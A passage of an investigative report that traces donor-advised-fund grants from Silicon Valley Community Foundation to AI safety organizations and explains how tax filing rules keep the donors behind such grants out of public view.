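With the November grant, these come to $3,884,337, or 39 percent of the $9,972,610 that SVCF gave BERI in 2022 and 2023. Excluding Founders Pledge's payments, SFF could account for another $1.1 million at most, which would leave about half of the total unexplained. The gap is probably smaller, because this list of Open Philanthropy's grants is incomplete. It omits, for example, $500,000 over two years that Open Philanthropy gave BERI for interns at CHAI, following a grant in February 2022.

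In 2024, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $713,000 to BERI for work on AI risk management and standards. SVCF and National Philanthropic Trust each gave BERI more than $1 million that year, and Coefficient Giving says it uses both, so the process of elimination no longer shows which one the money came through.

SVCF reported a grant of $1,455,200 to the Center for AI Safety for 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes at the center, and SFF recommended $22,000 in the first half of 2023. These add up to $1,455,000, which is $200 less than SVCF's figure. There are few published grants to combine, so a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the two grants explain the figure only if SVCF recorded both in 2023, and this match combines grants from two advisers, while the FAR AI match for 2022 needs only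 one.

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of $1,866,559 to the center, to cover about a year of operations. That is larger than SVCF's grant to the center in either 2023 or 2024, and it matches neither of the two grants that Grantable lists from Good Ventures. If a grant of that size can be missing from the data, the $2 million for MATS could also have come from a payer that Grantable doesn't list. SVCF is still the most likely payer because Open Philanthropy is known to have had an account there.

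### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has made grants under its own name and been a donor in SFF's rounds. Its clearest connection to the money examined here is a grant to FAR AI. The institute's *FAR AI, Inc* (2023) lists $1,858,000 as the "amount recommended" for general support.

Grantable doesn't list the institute among FAR AI's funders, although it lists the institute's $365,000 grant to BERI in 2024. The word "recommended" might mean that another organization made the payment. Of FAR AI's listed funders in 2023, only SVCF gave enough to cover the whole $1,858,000.

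The case for SVCF is weaker than it was for Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI, because several funders' grants could account for the same money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $906,500 to FAR AI in three grants, and SFF recommended $3,555,000. The institute's grant brings the total to $6,319,500, but SVCF and Founders Pledge together gave FAR AI only $5,334,013. Some of the recommended money must have come through another payer, come in another year or never arrived. The amounts don't show whose grant was left out, so the institute's link to SVCF's 2023 grant remains unproven.

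### Grants whose donors remain unknown

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI lists its main supporters for 2025 as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research group at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund. The list covers commitments made in 2025, so it doesn't identify the donors behind SVCF's 2024 grant.

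Statements by donors and recipients do help identify the source of grants from a different intermediary, National Philanthropic Trust. It gave FAR AI $14,420,253 in 2025, compared with $150,000 in 2023. Coefficient Giving says it has an account there, and FAR AI names Coefficient Giving as a main supporter. That makes Coefficient Giving the most likely source of much of the money, though no published grant confirms this.

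The largest AI safety grant in SVCF's 2024 return, $10,000,000 to Constellation, has no known donor. SFF doesn't list any grant to Constellation. Coefficient Giving is a possible source because it uses SVCF, but so is any other donor with a large SVCF account and an interest in AI safety.

SFF's published grants could account for at most 16 percent of the $4,042,029 that MATS received from SVCF, since SFF recommended $639,000 for MATS in 2024. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative received $1,849,420 from SVCF in 2024 but doesn't appear in SFF's list until 2026.

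## What the tax rules leave out of public view

Under federal tax rules, SVCF reports its large donors confidentially to the IRS and its recipients publicly, but no form links donors to recipients. Other rules keep individual accounts, the recipients of foreign grants, and projects within larger institutions out of public view.

### Donors' names

Charities list their large contributors for the IRS on Schedule B of Form 990. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity like SVCF can leave contributors' names and addresses out of the public copy. It must include the amounts, unless an amount would clearly identify the contributor. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the tax code also forbids the IRS to disclose a charity's contributors unless the charity is a private foundation.

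Even the confidential copy of the donor schedule can omit very large donors. Charities normally list everyone who gives $5,000 or more, but a charity that gets at least a third of its support from the public can list only those who gave more than 2 percent of the year's contributions. SVCF received $3,134,207,428 in contributions in 2024, so its threshold under this option would have been about $62.7 million. If SVCF uses the option, someone could have put $60 million into an account that year without appearing on the schedule.

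The recipient's Schedule B lists SVCF, the legal contributor, rather than the donor who recommended the grant. Constellation would report $10,000,000 from SVCF even if its staff knew who had recommended the grant. *DAF-to-DAF Giving Reached $7 Billion in 2024*, published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants tighter rules, describes donors as anonymous "even to the IRS". That is about right for grants out of a fund but too strong for gifts into one, since the IRS sees many of the large gifts.

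Sometimes even the charity that receives a grant doesn't know who the donor was. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, describe a congressional hearing at which members asked Acting Attorney General Matthew Whitaker who had funded the nonprofit he used to work for. He said he didn't know, because the money had come from a donor-advised fund.

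### Individual accounts

Schedule I has no column for the donor-advised fund that a grant came from. In 2016 SVCF went beyond the legal minimum by publishing a searchable catalog of its 2015 grants, which users could sort by cause, type of fund, recipient and location. Al Cantor, a consultant and critic of donor-advised funds, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that SVCF still wasn't showing which funds had made which grants, or how many funds were inactive. Emmett Carson, then SVCF's chief executive, replied that the critics had yet to identify a single fund that broke the law. His reply doesn't really answer the objection, because outsiders can't check individual funds for abuse without seeing their records.

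The accounts appear on Schedule D only as a group. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024), a sponsoring organization reports the number of its donor-advised funds and their total contributions, grants and year-end value. Suppose SVCF had only two funds with $100 million each, and one granted $30 million while the other granted nothing. A reader would see two funds and $30 million in grants, which looks like a healthy payout.

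The grant figure also includes transfers between accounts at SVCF. If a donor moves $10 million from a family account to a daughter's account, reported grants rise by $10 million, but no outside charity gets anything. A fund that supports only one named organization doesn't legally count as a donor-advised fund, so SVCF would report an account set up solely for MATS in a separate column.

### Grants abroad

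The public can't see who receives foreign grants. Schedule F has columns for the recipient's name and tax number, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell filers to leave them blank. The form still shows the region, purpose, amount and method of payment.

Of SVCF's $160 million in foreign grants for 2024, Siviq lists $99,474,305 for Europe, including Britain. This is nearly four times the narrow count of AI safety grants for that year. Most of it presumably went to other causes, but if only 5 percent went to European AI safety groups, the narrow count would be too low by about $5 million, or a fifth. Readers can't check this from SVCF's return, so a British group that wants the public to know about such a grant has to announce it.

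### Transfers between sponsoring organizations

In 2024, SVCF labeled its $1.59 billion transfer to National Philanthropic Trust "General Nonprofit Support". It sent at least $82 million more to four other sponsors of donor-advised funds: Fidelity, Goldman Sachs, Daffy and Schwab.

SVCF also receives money from National Philanthropic Trust. Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* lists $925,584,282 from the trust to SVCF over 2022–2024. The trust gave $366 million in 2024, nearly 12 percent of all the contributions SVCF received that year.

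A donor might give stock to National Philanthropic Trust in 2020, move $5 million from there to an SVCF account in 2023, and recommend a grant to an AI safety group in 2024. The trust would report a grant to SVCF. SVCF would report a contribution from the trust and, a year later, a grant to the group. The donor's name would appear, if anywhere, on the trust's confidential Schedule B for 2020. Even an investigator with access to all the confidential schedules would still have to guess whose money funded the grant.

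The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that sponsors sent each other $7.5 billion in 2024, nearly 12 percent of all grants from donor-advised funds. It suggests that some donors move their money for ordinary reasons, such as a change of investment manager, lower fees or a sponsor that refuses their recommendations, and that others want to be harder to identify. There is no public evidence of why the money left SVCF in 2024, but a transfer that large looks more like a change of provider than an attempt to hide a few grants. In either case, the public can no longer trace the money from SVCF to the organizations that eventually receive it.

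Occasionally a funder's own tax return shows some of the missing information. The Sobrato Family Foundation lists the names and numbers of the SVCF accounts it pays into. The Future of Life Institute reported a $2,470,096 grant to SVCF in 2024 for five purposes: Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; the Collective Intelligence Project; the Elders, a group of former world leaders; and university research on nuclear war. SVCF granted the Collective Intelligence Project $900,000 that year. The institute probably supplied some of that money, but its share can't be determined from the reported amounts because it gave one sum for all five purposes.

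### Projects inside other organizations

When an AI safety project has no legal status of its own, Schedule I lists only its host. For example, SVCF's return doesn't show which of Ashgro's projects benefited from the 2024 grant.

Ashgro's own return may not show where the money went either. The IRS excludes grants to affiliates that aren't separate legal entities from Schedule I, so when a fiscal sponsor runs a project in-house, its return reports the project's spending as salaries, rent and travel. If the sponsor instead makes a grant to an independent researcher in the United States, it reports the type of grant, the number of recipients and the total, but no names, so a researcher could live on money from an SVCF account for years without being named in a public return.

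In 2024, SVCF gave a combined $30.9 million or so to Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT, which all have researchers who work on AI safety. Most of the money was surely for something else, but the sum is larger than the whole narrow count, so even a modest share for AI safety would raise that count noticeably.

### Delay

SVCF filed its 2023 return on November 7, 2024, according to GrantWatch's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. The Skoll Fund, a charity attached to SVCF, signed its 2024 return on November 15, 2025, according to its *Form 990* (2025). On that schedule, a grant that SVCF makes in January 2026 becomes public about 22 months later, in November 2027. If a donor recommends a grant in the last days of December and SVCF approves it in January, the grant becomes public a year later than if SVCF had approved it in December.

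This delay is long enough that an AI policy group could open, campaign on a bill and close before its first SVCF grant became public. Voluntary publication is much faster. SFF had already listed grants from its 2026 round when the latest SVCF return on Siviq was for 2024.

### The argument over anonymity

Critics of donor-advised funds often complain about idle money and hidden donors together, but the two complaints are quite different. People on both sides of politics object to idle money because the funds have no payout deadline. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, criticizes SVCF because its assets grew by 64 percent in 2017 while its giving in the Bay Area fell by 46 percent. The complaint about idle money has little to do with the AI safety grants, since that money has left the accounts.

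The complaint about hidden donors applies here because some of these recipients want to change the law, and voters and legislators can't see who pays them. Flannery and Mittendorf tested whether donors more generally use donor-advised funds to support politically engaged charities anonymously. They looked at tax returns from 2020 to 2022 and counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1 percent of its budget on lobbying or had ties to election campaigning, mostly through affiliates. Sponsors of donor-advised funds supported such charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other donors.

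Private foundations have to publish both their major donors and their grants, but a foundation that gives through a donor-advised fund needs to list only the fund's sponsor. The study found that sponsors that got more of their money from foundations also gave more to politically engaged charities. This is what one would expect if some foundations were avoiding disclosure, but wealthy families with foundations may also simply care more about politics. The study is also a poor fit for much of SVCF's AI safety money, most of which went to groups that provide research, training and office space.

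A donor-advised fund conceals far more from the public than a private foundation does, but little more than a direct gift would, because a charity can also withhold the names of its direct donors. If Constellation's donor had paid directly, the public could have seen an unnamed $10,000,000 contribution on Constellation's Schedule B, with no SVCF entry to investigate, though the IRS would have had the name. The critics' case therefore best supports treating these funds like private foundations. A reform aimed only at the funds would leave direct gifts as private as they are now.

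Defenders of donor privacy answer that donors have good reasons to want it, including avoiding harassment and unwanted appeals for money. Their main legal authority is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California had required charities to give the state attorney general their unredacted Schedule B, which names major donors. The attorney general was supposed to keep the schedules confidential but had let many become public. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It held that the state was collecting the names of huge numbers of donors but seldom using them to investigate fraud, and that collecting them could deter people from supporting causes they believed in.

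The decision makes a broad state demand for donors' names very hard to defend, but it doesn't establish a general right to anonymous giving. The IRS still collects Schedule B, and private foundations still publish their contributors' names. The decision also offers little guidance on rules that would leave names out, such as a requirement to publish each account's yearly payout.

The fear of retaliation has some basis in AI. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, saying it had legitimate questions about who was funding them. The groups considered this intimidation. A supporter of disclosure could reply that a company shouldn't need a subpoena to find out who funds a political campaign against it. Both readings seem reasonable.

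The argument that anonymity spares donors unwanted appeals is weaker, since a donor can hire someone to decline them. Donors can also name themselves, as SFF's published list shows, though SVCF doesn't comment on specific donors, according to the Associated Press. But voluntary disclosure can't replace a rule if the aim is to find undue influence, because the donors with the most to hide or fear are the least likely to come forward.

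### Attempts at reform

Congress last rewrote the rules for donor-advised funds in 2006. Leff (2026), a law-review article on that legislation, describes its limits on self-dealing and noncharitable payments as stricter than those for private foundations. These limits restrict what donors can do with the money but don't require their names to be made public.

The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021, was mainly meant to speed up grants from donor-advised funds. Donors could have kept the immediate deduction if the money went out within about 15 years, or waited longer and taken the deduction only when a charity received it. Community foundations like SVCF would have had easier rules for small accounts and for larger ones that paid out 5 percent a year. The bill would also have made it harder for charities to count grants from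 unnamed fund donors as broad public support, which would have given recipients a reason to ask for names. But those names would have gone into confidential files, so the public still wouldn't have learned who was behind any of the grants.

The Council on Foundations opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Kathleen Enright, argued in Inside Philanthropy's *Major Philanthropy Sector Groups Are Dragging Their Feet* (2023) that it would add cost and complexity without moving more money to working charities. A coalition of community foundations spent $900,000 on lobbying, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and Vanguard Charitable and Charles Schwab spent $500,000 each. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, and the July 2025 tax law did not impose a payout deadline or donor disclosure on donor-advised funds.

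In November 2023, the Treasury proposed rules that would define more precisely which accounts count as donor-advised funds, who counts as an adviser and which payments are taxable. One much-disputed provision would restrict payments from a fund to an investment manager who also handles the donor's personal money. Beasley (2024), in *IRS considers cracking down on $230 billion charitable sector*, reported that the IRS was still weighing reform in May 2024, and the Treasury had issued no final version by late 2025. Final rules like these might change how SVCF classifies some accounts, but they wouldn't reveal which donor was behind a grant.

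Around 2020, California legislators considered bills that would have made sponsors report more to the state attorney general. The most ambitious idea was to report each account's activity without naming donors. None of these bills became law. Account-level figures would have settled Cantor's question about inactive funds, and might have shown that one SVCF account paid out exactly $10,000,000 in a year. A reader could then have guessed that the account belonged to Constellation's donor, but would have had only an account number to identify the donor by.
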